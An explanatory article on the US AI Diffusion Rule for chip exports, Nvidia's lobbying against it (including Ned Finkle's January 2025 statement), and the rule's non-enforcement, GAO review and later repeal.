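# Nvidia, Ned Finkle and the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule

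## Ned Finkle's role and what the AI Diffusion Rule required

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. Ned Finkle was its vice president of government affairs in January 2025, when the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences worldwide for exports of the most powerful of those chips. It came out a week before President Biden left office, and Finkle publicly attacked it the same day. Four months later, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

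### Finkle's position at Nvidia

A vice president of government affairs handles a company's dealings with legislators and agencies. Nvidia's federal lobbying registration names Finkle as the company's contact. The listing makes Finkle responsible for the filings but does not show which officials Finkle met or what Finkle asked of them.

The job had involved little public advocacy. Goldman (2025) reported in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips* that Nvidia had long preferred to argue its case through trade associations and had spent little on lobbying relative to its size, with $90,000 in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, endorsed neither candidate in the 2024 presidential election. A signed attack on a sitting administration was therefore a departure, prompted by the scope of the rule.

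### Chip controls before 2025

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on who needs one.

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed licences to ship the A100 and the H100, its best data-centre chips, to China and Russia. Broader controls on China's chip and supercomputing industries followed in October. The limits depended on two properties of a chip: its peak performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds to cover those chips too. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies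 with a Chinese parent wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to stay under the new limits. As of early 2025 Nvidia had received no licences to ship the restricted products to China.

Under these controls, buyers in much of the world still needed no licence, so someone could buy chips there and send them on to China, a practice known as diversion. Goldman pointed to a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report on an "underground network" that moved Nvidia chips into China, partly through sellers in Singapore.

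The official case for the rule went beyond smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice of the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), begins with the AI models themselves, citing intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. If that is right, the location of the largest chip clusters matters even without smuggling, because whoever controls a cluster can train such a model. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, traces this concern partly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which wanted large numbers of AI chips and had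 foreign policies of their own.

The argument about where clusters are located is more speculative than the one about smuggling, because it depends on forecasts of what future models will be able to do and on a guess about which governments will remain friendly. It was also the reason the rule had to be worldwide. If smuggling had been the only concern, officials could have targeted the few places it went through.

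### Three groups of countries

BIS started by requiring a licence for every export of a covered chip to any destination. It then relaxed or tightened that requirement according to where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters.

The rule placed the lightest restrictions on eighteen partners, listed in AGORA's archived copy of the regulatory text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025): Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company headquartered in one of these places, or in the United States, could receive chips in any of them without a licence. Each buyer still had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders, and not to rent them to companies from outside the partner countries for training the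 most advanced models. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore slightly overstated the case when it described such sales as free of restrictions.

The most restricted group was China, Macau, Russia and the other countries under US arms embargoes, for which BIS kept its existing presumption that it would refuse a licence.

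All other countries fell in between and faced caps. Nvidia counted more than 150 of them. Some were close friends of the United States, and Goldman named Israel, Mexico, Poland and Switzerland as examples. Lawyers and companies usually call the partners Tier 1, the capped countries Tier 2 and the embargoed countries Tier 3.

The headquarters test made the rule stricter than one based on location alone. A Chinese company's data centre in Frankfurt counted as Chinese, and an Israeli company's subsidiary in London could not use the exception for partners, even though the UK was a partner country.

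### The national caps, and how to count them

BIS allocated each capped country 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. TPP measures a chip's computing power and is roughly the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

Take the H100. It performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing the cap by that figure gives the number of chips:

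790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

This matches the figure of 50,000 advanced chips per country in the White House fact sheet. The regulation caps TPP rather than the number of chips, so fewer chips would have fit under the cap as chips improved. The same allocation would have covered only 25,000 chips with twice the H100's TPP.

BIS would presume that it should approve licences below the cap and would refuse those above it. The cap applied to the cumulative total of chips licensed to the country, counting only those licensed from the start of 2025. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security could have its cap raised by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100s. Each application needed a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and a licence would generally last one year instead of the usual four.

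The cap of 50,000 chips was large for hospitals, universities and most businesses, but not for a country that wanted to train its own leading model. A single such model could already need tens of thousands of chips, and the cap had to last three years and cover every buyer without another way to get chips.

### Small orders and trusted operators

The rule also offered routes besides the national caps, the simplest of which was an exception for small orders. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up the national cap. The limit covered purchases by the buyer's whole corporate family from all suppliers combined, so that nobody could split a large order into small ones. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell below this limit, but a few very large orders can account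 for most of the chips sold, and therefore most of Nvidia's revenue.

Large data-centre operators could apply for trusted status, which came in two kinds.

A company from the United States or a partner country could become a "Universal Validated End User", which let it build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries under a single approval. It could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the United States and partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power at home. A company with this status and the equivalent of a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in one capped country, which is more than that country's entire national cap.

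A company from anywhere outside the embargoed countries could apply to become a "National Validated End User". This status covered one country at a time and gave the company an allocation that grew every quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. It depended on an arrangement between Washington and the government concerned.

The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that chips held by either kind of trusted operator would not count against the host country's cap.

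| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap, doubled by agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Trusted status required operators to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud systems holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and to have an outside assessor certify this every year. Core server areas could not have windows, and buildings needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to report their chips to BIS twice a year and show that they no longer depended on advanced chips from Chinese companies.

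The caps therefore most restricted local firms and governments in the middle group that wanted big clusters of their own but could not get trusted status. American cloud companies could still build on a large scale in those countries, so for a country like Poland or Switzerland, the rule affected who would own the chips more than whether they would arrive.

### Control on model weights

The rule also controlled the export of AI models' weights, which BIS had never done before. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

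According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the rule's control on model weights would at first apply to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Sending these weights abroad would require a licence, with a presumption of refusal for any recipient headquartered outside the United States and the partner countries. American and partner companies could store weights in capped countries without a licence if the facility met the security conditions. The control would also cover weights that foreign developers produced on advanced chips made with US technology.

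Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, even if its training had passed the 10^26 threshold. This exemption would widen whenever someone published a stronger open model. It had some logic, since restricting weights achieves little when better ones are freely available. It also meant that the scope of an American export control would depend partly on what developers in other countries, including China, chose to release.

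### Dates

BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule, a regulation that takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments on it. It took effect on January 13, 2025, the day it was announced, and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on January 15. The main compliance date was May 15, 2025, which was also the deadline for public comments. Certain security standards for trusted data centres had a later compliance date, January 15, 2026. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, gives the same dates for the rule's effect, publication and compliance.

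For four months the rule was law, but no exporter had to turn down an order because of it. BIS said it wanted to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it. The delay also left a new administration to decide whether to go through with the rule, and nobody could be sure in January what it would do. Goldman thought Trump might prove as hawkish as Biden on chips, and might like the licences as leverage in trade talks.

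### What was at stake for Nvidia

Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $130.5 billion for the fiscal year ending January 26, 2025, more than double the year before. Customers outside the United States accounted for 53% of that revenue. China, including Hong Kong, accounted for about 13%, or $17.1 billion. China's share of data-centre sales was well below its level before the October 2023 controls.

The AI Diffusion Rule had little effect on Nvidia's Chinese business, which older controls already covered. It newly exposed the rest of Nvidia's foreign revenue, about 40% of the company's total revenue. It is hard to say how much of that came from capped countries, because some of these customers were in partner countries and Nvidia sorts revenue by billing address, which may differ from where the chips end up.

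The licence requirement would have covered nearly all of Nvidia's data-centre range, from the A100 to the new Blackwell systems, along with any future chip above the thresholds. Nvidia also told investors that the trusted operators might favour their own chips over Nvidia's. This was plausible because the companies best placed to win universal status were the big American cloud providers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design AI chips. By steering foreign demand towards their data centres, the rule would have strengthened customers who were also becoming Nvidia's competitors.

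## How Nvidia lobbied against the rule, January to May 2025

Finkle's statement of January 13, 2025 is the only post listed under Finkle's name on Nvidia's blog. Finkle praised Trump's first term near the start and at the end. Finkle also claimed that officials had drafted the rule in secret, that it covered technology found in gaming PCs, and that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security.

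### Secrecy and gaming PCs

In Nvidia's statement, Finkle described the rule as more than 200 pages of regulation "drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". His criticism was partly justified, because BIS never published a draft for comment and invited comments only after the rule was already law. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule before issuing it, and Congress does not vote on such rules.

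The White House fact sheet described months of consultation with companies, allied governments and members of Congress from both parties. The industry also knew roughly what was coming. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud and software company Oracle, attacked the plan in a long blog post on January 5, eight days before its release. Companies could fairly complain that they had no formal chance to change the text, but that did not make the process secret.

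The point about gaming PCs was true but mattered little in practice. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, performs about 330 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 5,300, and the export rules treated a chip as advanced if its TPP was 4,800 or more. The 2023 controls already covered the card, and Nvidia had made a slower version for China. Outside the embargoed countries, though, the exception for small orders would have let a single buyer receive about 5,000 of these cards a year without a licence, so gamers would not have noticed the rule and few shops would have.

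Finkle used the word "mainstream" five times in the statement, to describe computers, AI and gaming PCs. The word fits a graphics card much better than an H100, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars and usually sits in a server with seven others. The licence requirement targeted large clusters of chips like the H100.

### Security and competitiveness

Finkle also wrote that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". Finkle's only argument for this was that some of the controlled technology was already widely available. Finkle did not mention diversion, the best-documented reason for extending licences beyond China, or address the officials' argument about where the largest clusters should be. Chips were already reaching China through other countries, so "nothing" is hard to defend. The more modest claim that worldwide caps would add little security and have serious drawbacks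 was at least arguable.

The charge about competitiveness was the most serious of the four. Finkle accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes" but said little about how the rule would hurt competitiveness. Glueck and, in February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries that could not count on American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers.

That depends on whether Chinese suppliers had chips to sell. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation who broadly supported the rule, argued that China could not yet make enough of them to fill the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under Trump, gave this view some support in June 2025, when he told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, would produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, most or all of them for China. Four countries buying up to their caps of 50,000 H100s each would have received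 as many chips as Huawei's maximum output, with more total computing power.

So buyers in the capped countries had few other suppliers to turn to in 2025. Whether that would have remained true is less clear. The caps were to last until 2027, and a government that has had to ask Washington for chips has a reason to help a second supplier get started. The caps never applied, so no one could observe how buyers would have responded. Finkle wrote that the rule was "already undercutting U.S. interests" before anyone had to comply with it, but he gave no example.

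### The appeal to Trump's first term

Finkle credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for American success in AI by letting companies "compete and win on merit without compromising national security". He ended by saying he looked forward to a return to such policies.

This was a selective history. Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act, the law under which BIS later wrote the diffusion rule. His first administration also put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and in 2020 it extended American controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment. Biden's officials applied the same kind of control to foreign production. The appeal still made sense as lobbying, because it allowed Trump to drop the rule as a Biden mistake without seeming soft on China.

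### Other companies and foreign governments

Many others in the industry also opposed the rule. On the day it was announced, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main lobby group for American chip companies, objected that the administration was rushing out a major change days before a presidential transition and without meaningful input from industry. Nvidia's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) lists the SIA among the company's trade associations, along with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and TechNet. It says that membership does not imply agreement with an association's positions, but on this rule Nvidia and the associations largely agreed.

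Microsoft's objection was narrower than Nvidia's. In a blog post on February 27, Smith asked the new administration to remove the caps on countries such as Poland, Switzerland and Israel but keep the security standards for data centres. With trusted status, Microsoft could probably have built data centres in those countries despite the caps. Its objection is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than Nvidia's that the caps were badly designed, although Microsoft could also have lost customers.

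The European Commission was the first foreign government body to complain. On January 13, commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the limits on some EU members, and that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also protested. These complaints helped Nvidia because they came from allies the Biden administration had wanted to keep close.

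### Huang's meetings and the manufacturing promise

After the inauguration, Jensen Huang was Nvidia's most visible advocate. According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government, Huang had kept away from Washington before Trump's election but then aligned Nvidia with the administration's AI policies. He met Trump at the White House on January 31, 2025. Nvidia said only that they had discussed semiconductors and AI policy.

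On April 14, Nvidia announced that it planned to produce up to $500 billion worth of AI infrastructure in the United States with TSMC, Foxconn and other partners. The Revolving Door Project describes this as a pledge to invest $500 billion over four years, but the figure is the value of the goods, not a sum Nvidia committed to spend. The plan fitted Trump's wish to bring factories back to the United States, and it gave Huang something to offer him. No public evidence shows that Trump ended the diffusion rule in exchange for it.

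On April 30, two weeks before the compliance date, Huang told reporters in Washington that the administration should change the rule to help American AI technology spread around the world. He was making Finkle's argument about competitiveness in a form that Trump's officials could adopt as their own policy.

The Revolving Door Project, a critic of both Trump and Huang, also lists a donation to Trump's inaugural fund and says that Huang paid $1 million to dine with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The list shows that Huang had access to Trump, but it doesn't show what Huang asked for or how much this influenced Trump, who had his own reasons to undo a Biden rule.

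### The exchange with Anthropic

The AI industry was divided over the rule. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came out in favour of it on April 30, the same day that Huang spoke. It asked BIS to lower the limit on the exception for small orders, arguing that smugglers could set up several companies and keep each one under the limit. It also asked for more money for enforcement and an easier way for capped countries with secure data centres to get more chips.

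Anthropic cited, as evidence of smuggling, people who had hidden processors in false pregnancy bellies and packed graphics chips with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these as "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics. The spokesperson said that American firms should concentrate on innovation and that the United States could not win in AI by manipulating regulators.

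Nvidia was partly right. A complete server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, too much to carry through customs under a coat. But the anecdotes came from press reports of customs seizures of smaller parts, and a single H100 card weighs under two kilograms. Nvidia also did not address the larger problem, which is that serious smugglers do not need disguises when they can order through a company in a third country and ship onwards with false papers. *The Wall Street Journal* had described this kind of trade in 2024. By December 2026 the Justice Department was investigating chip smuggling and had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*.

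Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute. Nvidia wanted to sell as many chips as it could to as many countries as possible. Anthropic relied heavily on chips from Amazon and Google, and it stood to gain if Chinese developers had less computing power. Anthropic had the stronger argument on whether smuggling was a real problem, but that did not settle whether smuggling justified caps on chip exports to Poland.

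### Money, staff and outside firms

Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose almost eightfold, from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.95 million in 2025, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by the campaign group Issue One. The Revolving Door Project puts the 2025 figure at $4.97 million. Nvidia seems to have spent all of the 2024 money on outside firms. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (2025) reports that Nvidia paid two firms $80,000 each in the first quarter of 2024, and four quarters at that rate would total exactly $640,000.

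Nvidia's lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2025 comes from the data company Quiver Quantitative (2025), which took it from Nvidia's filing, and the third-quarter figure comes from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Subtracting both from the investor coalition ICCR's total of $3.46 million for the first three quarters leaves about $620,000 for the second. This matches the total of $1.6 million for the first half of the year in Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* (2025). For 2026, the first-quarter figure comes from Nvidia (2026) and the second-quarter figure from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

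| Period | Federal lobbying by Nvidia | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, whole year | $640,000 | Issue One |
| January to March 2025 | $940,000 | Quiver Quantitative |
| April to June 2025 | about $620,000 | calculated from ICCR's total |
| July to September 2025 | $1.9 million | Axios |
| October to December 2025 | $1.44 million | Quiver Quantitative |
| January to March 2026 | $1.29 million | Nvidia |
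| April to June 2026 | $1.25 million | Issue One |

The timing of Nvidia's lobbying spending counts against the idea that money killed the diffusion rule. Nvidia spent about $1.56 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, on all subjects, and some of that came after the May announcement that the rule would be rescinded. More than two thirds of the year's spending fell in the second half, when the rule was no longer a threat and Nvidia was lobbying on bills about chips for China. Even then, Nvidia spent modestly for the industry. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, and Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than Nvidia did that quarter.

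These sums leave out whatever Nvidia's trade associations spent on its behalf. According to the Revolving Door Project, the SIA spent $1.82 million on federal lobbying in 2025, ITI $2.88 million and TechNet $1.97 million. ICCR complains that Nvidia does not disclose how much of its payments to such groups goes to lobbying.

Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter, which Finkle signed on April 25, lists only two in-house lobbyists: Finkle and Stewart Barber. Barber had worked in the White House and the US trade representative's office during Trump's first term. Under trade, the report lists lobbying on the AI Diffusion Rule, identified by its Federal Register number as BIS interim final rule 00636. The two lobbied both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the White House science office.

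By the first quarter of 2026 the team had grown to five. Zachary Isakowitz had worked for the Republican congressman Michael McCaul and in Trump's first Treasury Department. David Shahoulian had been a senior Homeland Security official and a chief counsel on the House Judiciary Committee. Flynn Rico-Johnson, a former aide to the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, worked at the Federal Communications Commission until June 2025, so he joined too late to take part in the lobbying over the rule.

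Nvidia also hired more outside lobbying firms. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, lists Tiber Creek Group, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck and BGR Government Affairs. A separate Legis1 report on the Brownstein registration lists ten lobbyists, including former senior aides to House leaders of both parties. BGR Government Affairs (2026) reported that its work for Nvidia began on August 14, 2025, three months after the administration dropped the rule, and reported $120,000 in fees for the last quarter of that year. Congress.wiki also lists the Nickles Group, with $320,000 over four filings.

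### Who led the work

Finkle wrote the public case against the rule and was one of two registered in-house lobbyists, but he probably did not set the strategy. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, appears to have been in charge. Nvidia's 2025 policy required anyone lobbying a government for the company to first get approval from its legal and government relations staff, including the general counsel and the vice president of external affairs. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026) describes Teter as overseeing the government affairs team from California, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026) puts legal work, lobbying and compliance under him. Huang told House investigators in December 2026 that Teter handled dealings with government agencies, according to the committee's Republican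 majority, whose summary Stanciuc reports.

Most of this evidence dates from 2026, when Huang had a motive to point to someone else, but it is consistent with the earlier policy. None of it suggests that Finkle ran the operation.

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Teter, a longtime SIA board member, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million at the association to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. That figure does not show what Nvidia spent against the diffusion rule, because the SIA effort was on behalf of many companies and concerned China, while the rule mainly affected other countries. The sum would also cover almost six years of SIA lobbying at its 2025 rate of spending. CBS's sources also said Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Howard Lutnick,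 Trump's commerce secretary, whose department was responsible for the rule.

It is less clear how the staff below Teter divided the work. A conference biography published by the industry group SEMI lists Barber, a senior director, as the lead on Nvidia's dealings with Congress and the executive branch. Finkle held the higher title and signed the filings, but Barber may have handled much of the daily contact with officials.

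In June 2026 Nvidia hired Bruce Andrews to run government affairs in Washington. According to Cherney's *Nvidia hires veteran lobbyist Bruce Andrews to head government affairs*, Andrews would be chief external affairs officer and report to Teter. He had been a Commerce Department official under Obama and later Intel's chief lobbyist. Nvidia declined to comment.

It is not publicly known whether Finkle still has the title of vice president or now works under Andrews. Finkle submitted Nvidia's lobbying report on April 20, 2026, and was still one of its five lobbyists. The company's federal registration still listed Finkle as the contact when it was last updated on July 7, almost four weeks after the news about Andrews. This suggests Finkle had not left by then, though companies can be slow to change such entries.

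## What the May 2025 announcement changed, and when the rule was repealed

The Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not repeal it until November 19, 2026. For the eighteen months in between, the rule remained in the export regulations, and exporters had to work out how much of it they still needed to follow.

### The announcement

Bloomberg reported on May 7, 2025 that the Trump administration planned to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*, the administration meant to act the next day and issue new guidance within a few months. A BIS spokesperson called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. Officials had not decided whether the replacement would be a regulation or an executive order. Nvidia's shares closed more than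 3% higher.

Nvidia welcomed the decision the same day through an unnamed spokesperson rather than Finkle, who had signed the company's attack on the rule in January. The spokesperson said that with the rule "revoked", America had a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to lead the next industrial revolution. The rule was not actually revoked until eighteen months later.

BIS formally announced the rescission the following week in a press release, dated May 12 in the PDF version and May 13 on the web. The web version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), says the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS said it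 would later publish a regulation to formalise the rescission, and a replacement rule.

BIS's complaints about innovation and paperwork resembled those of Finkle and the industry associations, while its diplomatic complaint was closer to the European Commission's. BIS offered no figures to support any of them, and it did not answer the Biden administration's argument about where the largest clusters of chips should be.

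### Three guidance documents

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. They created no new licensing system but warned companies about how BIS read the existing rules.

The most contentious concerned Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. US export law forbids anyone to deal in an item knowing that someone has broken the export rules in making or shipping it. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably made these chips with American technology and without the required licence, so a company using them could be breaking US law too. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that BIS first said using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US controls. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted in a May 16 update that BIS had since softened its press release. The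 revised version only alerts industry to "the risks" of using such chips.

Another document covered American chips used to train AI models for Chinese companies. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI diffusion rule* explains that an exporter who knew of such use could need a licence even for a sale that otherwise required none. BIS was concerned that these models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It could also put a foreign company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for training such a model, even if the company had broken no export rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*. The remaining document listed warning signs of diversion and checks sellers should make on their customers.

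Under the guidance, much depended on what the exporter knew, or should have known, about the customer, whereas under the AI Diffusion Rule an exporter could look up a country and a quantity.

### The Gulf deals and Huang's verdict

Axios reported that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had been lobbying hard for looser restrictions. Trump visited both countries in the week of the announcement. On May 13 Nvidia said it would sell 18,000 of its newest Blackwell chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, as the first part of a much larger project. Two days later the American and Emirati governments announced a giant data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times the number of H100s that the national cap would have allowed over three years.

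The cap no longer applied once Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, but these sales still needed licences because the October 2023 controls already covered both countries. Humain and the Emirati company G42 waited until November 2025 for Commerce to authorise up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each.

In Taipei on May 21, Huang said that the assumptions behind the AI Diffusion Rule had proved "fundamentally flawed" and that export control had been "a failure". As evidence of that failure, he cited Nvidia's shrinking share of the Chinese market and the growth of Chinese competitors. Both followed from the older controls on China. The AI Diffusion Rule could hardly have failed in that sense, since no exporter had ever had to comply with it.

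### Non-enforcement and rescission

To rescind a rule, an agency has to issue another regulation that removes it. A promise not to enforce the rule is weaker, because the text stays in place and a later official can withdraw the promise. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties for an export violation, so a new administration could in principle have pursued companies over shipments from 2025, although they would have had a good defence if they had relied on BIS's promise.

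Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject it by a special procedure. Commerce had not sent the press release to Congress or GAO.

Commerce replied that the release was only the first step in a longer process, and that the department had used it to tell the public how it would exercise its discretion. In its decision of May 12, 2026, GAO accepted only the first point, agreeing that the rescission was not final because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore remained in legal effect, and Commerce acknowledged that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of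 federal rules.

GAO found that the order not to enforce the rule, by contrast, was not provisional. Commerce had asked for no comments, issued no draft and applied the policy to everyone at once. Commerce also argued that this was ordinary enforcement discretion, citing a 2018 Justice Department policy on prosecuting illegal border crossings. GAO replied that the 2018 policy changed how the Justice Department pursued offenders but not their legal duties, whereas Commerce had in practice suspended the duties themselves. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to present the policy as an internal matter. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect.

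That reasoning is persuasive, but it changed little. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. The rule was still legally in force for exporters, but BIS went on ignoring it under a policy that GAO considered procedurally invalid. The law firm Pillsbury described companies as having to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

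The AI Diffusion Rule had created exceptions as well as requirements, and had written some of BIS's earlier guidance into the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity, from May 2025 until the repeal, about whether the exceptions and guidance still applied.

### Could Chinese subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips?

The most serious consequence of this uncertainty concerned Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Since November 17, 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

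The AI Diffusion Rule moved this 2023 requirement from § 744.23, the section on particular buyers and uses, into the new worldwide licence requirement in § 742.6. That made sense as long as BIS meant to enforce the worldwide requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not, it made no exception for the older control, which was now in the same paragraph. Rosenbaum and Levitt quote BIS as saying it "received questions" about whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement.

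On Sunday, May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that it was. An anonymous paper written two days earlier, which then circulated in Washington, warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". Freifeld and Potkin, who saw the paper, reported for Reuters that Commerce had created the opening with the May 2025 announcement. A BIS spokesperson answered that the guidance only clarified requirements in place since 2023.

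Both accounts are partly right. The regulations required a licence for these sales throughout, first in the 2023 text and then in the AI Diffusion Rule that replaced it, but confidence that BIS would enforce the requirement lapsed. The dispute does stem from the unenforced rule, but through an accident of drafting. Biden's officials moved the 2023 control into the new rule, and Trump's officials suspended that rule without saying what would happen to the control. If BIS had published a proper rescission in 2025, it would have had to restore the 2023 text or openly drop it.

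The number of chips that went through the gap is much less certain. One industry source told Freifeld and Potkin that it was in the hundreds of thousands, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had bought Blackwell chips "very likely at scale". Neither estimate comes with shipping records. If the industry source is right, the subsidiaries received at least as many chips as the 200,000 Kessler had given as Huawei's maximum output for 2025, and the chips they received were better.

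An Nvidia official said the guidance changed nothing for the company because Commerce had already sent it a letter requiring a licence for such shipments. That may well be true, but such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and many customers buy Nvidia's chips inside servers from other manufacturers. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* says the officials were worried about these servers. On June 2, Senators Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting America's best AI chips reach Chinese companies.

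The guidance did not recover any chips. BIS told "bona fide" data-centre operators, a term it did not define, that they could keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice. McGuire also pointed out that BIS had not said whether it was enforcing the extra checks that chip factories such as TSMC were supposed to make on orders that might come from Chinese front companies.

### The replacement that Commerce withdrew

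By then Commerce had tried once to replace the rule. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda said BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and then issue a more streamlined replacement. On February 26, 2026, Commerce sent a final rule, "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House office that reviews regulations. It withdrew that final rule on March 13 without giving a reason.

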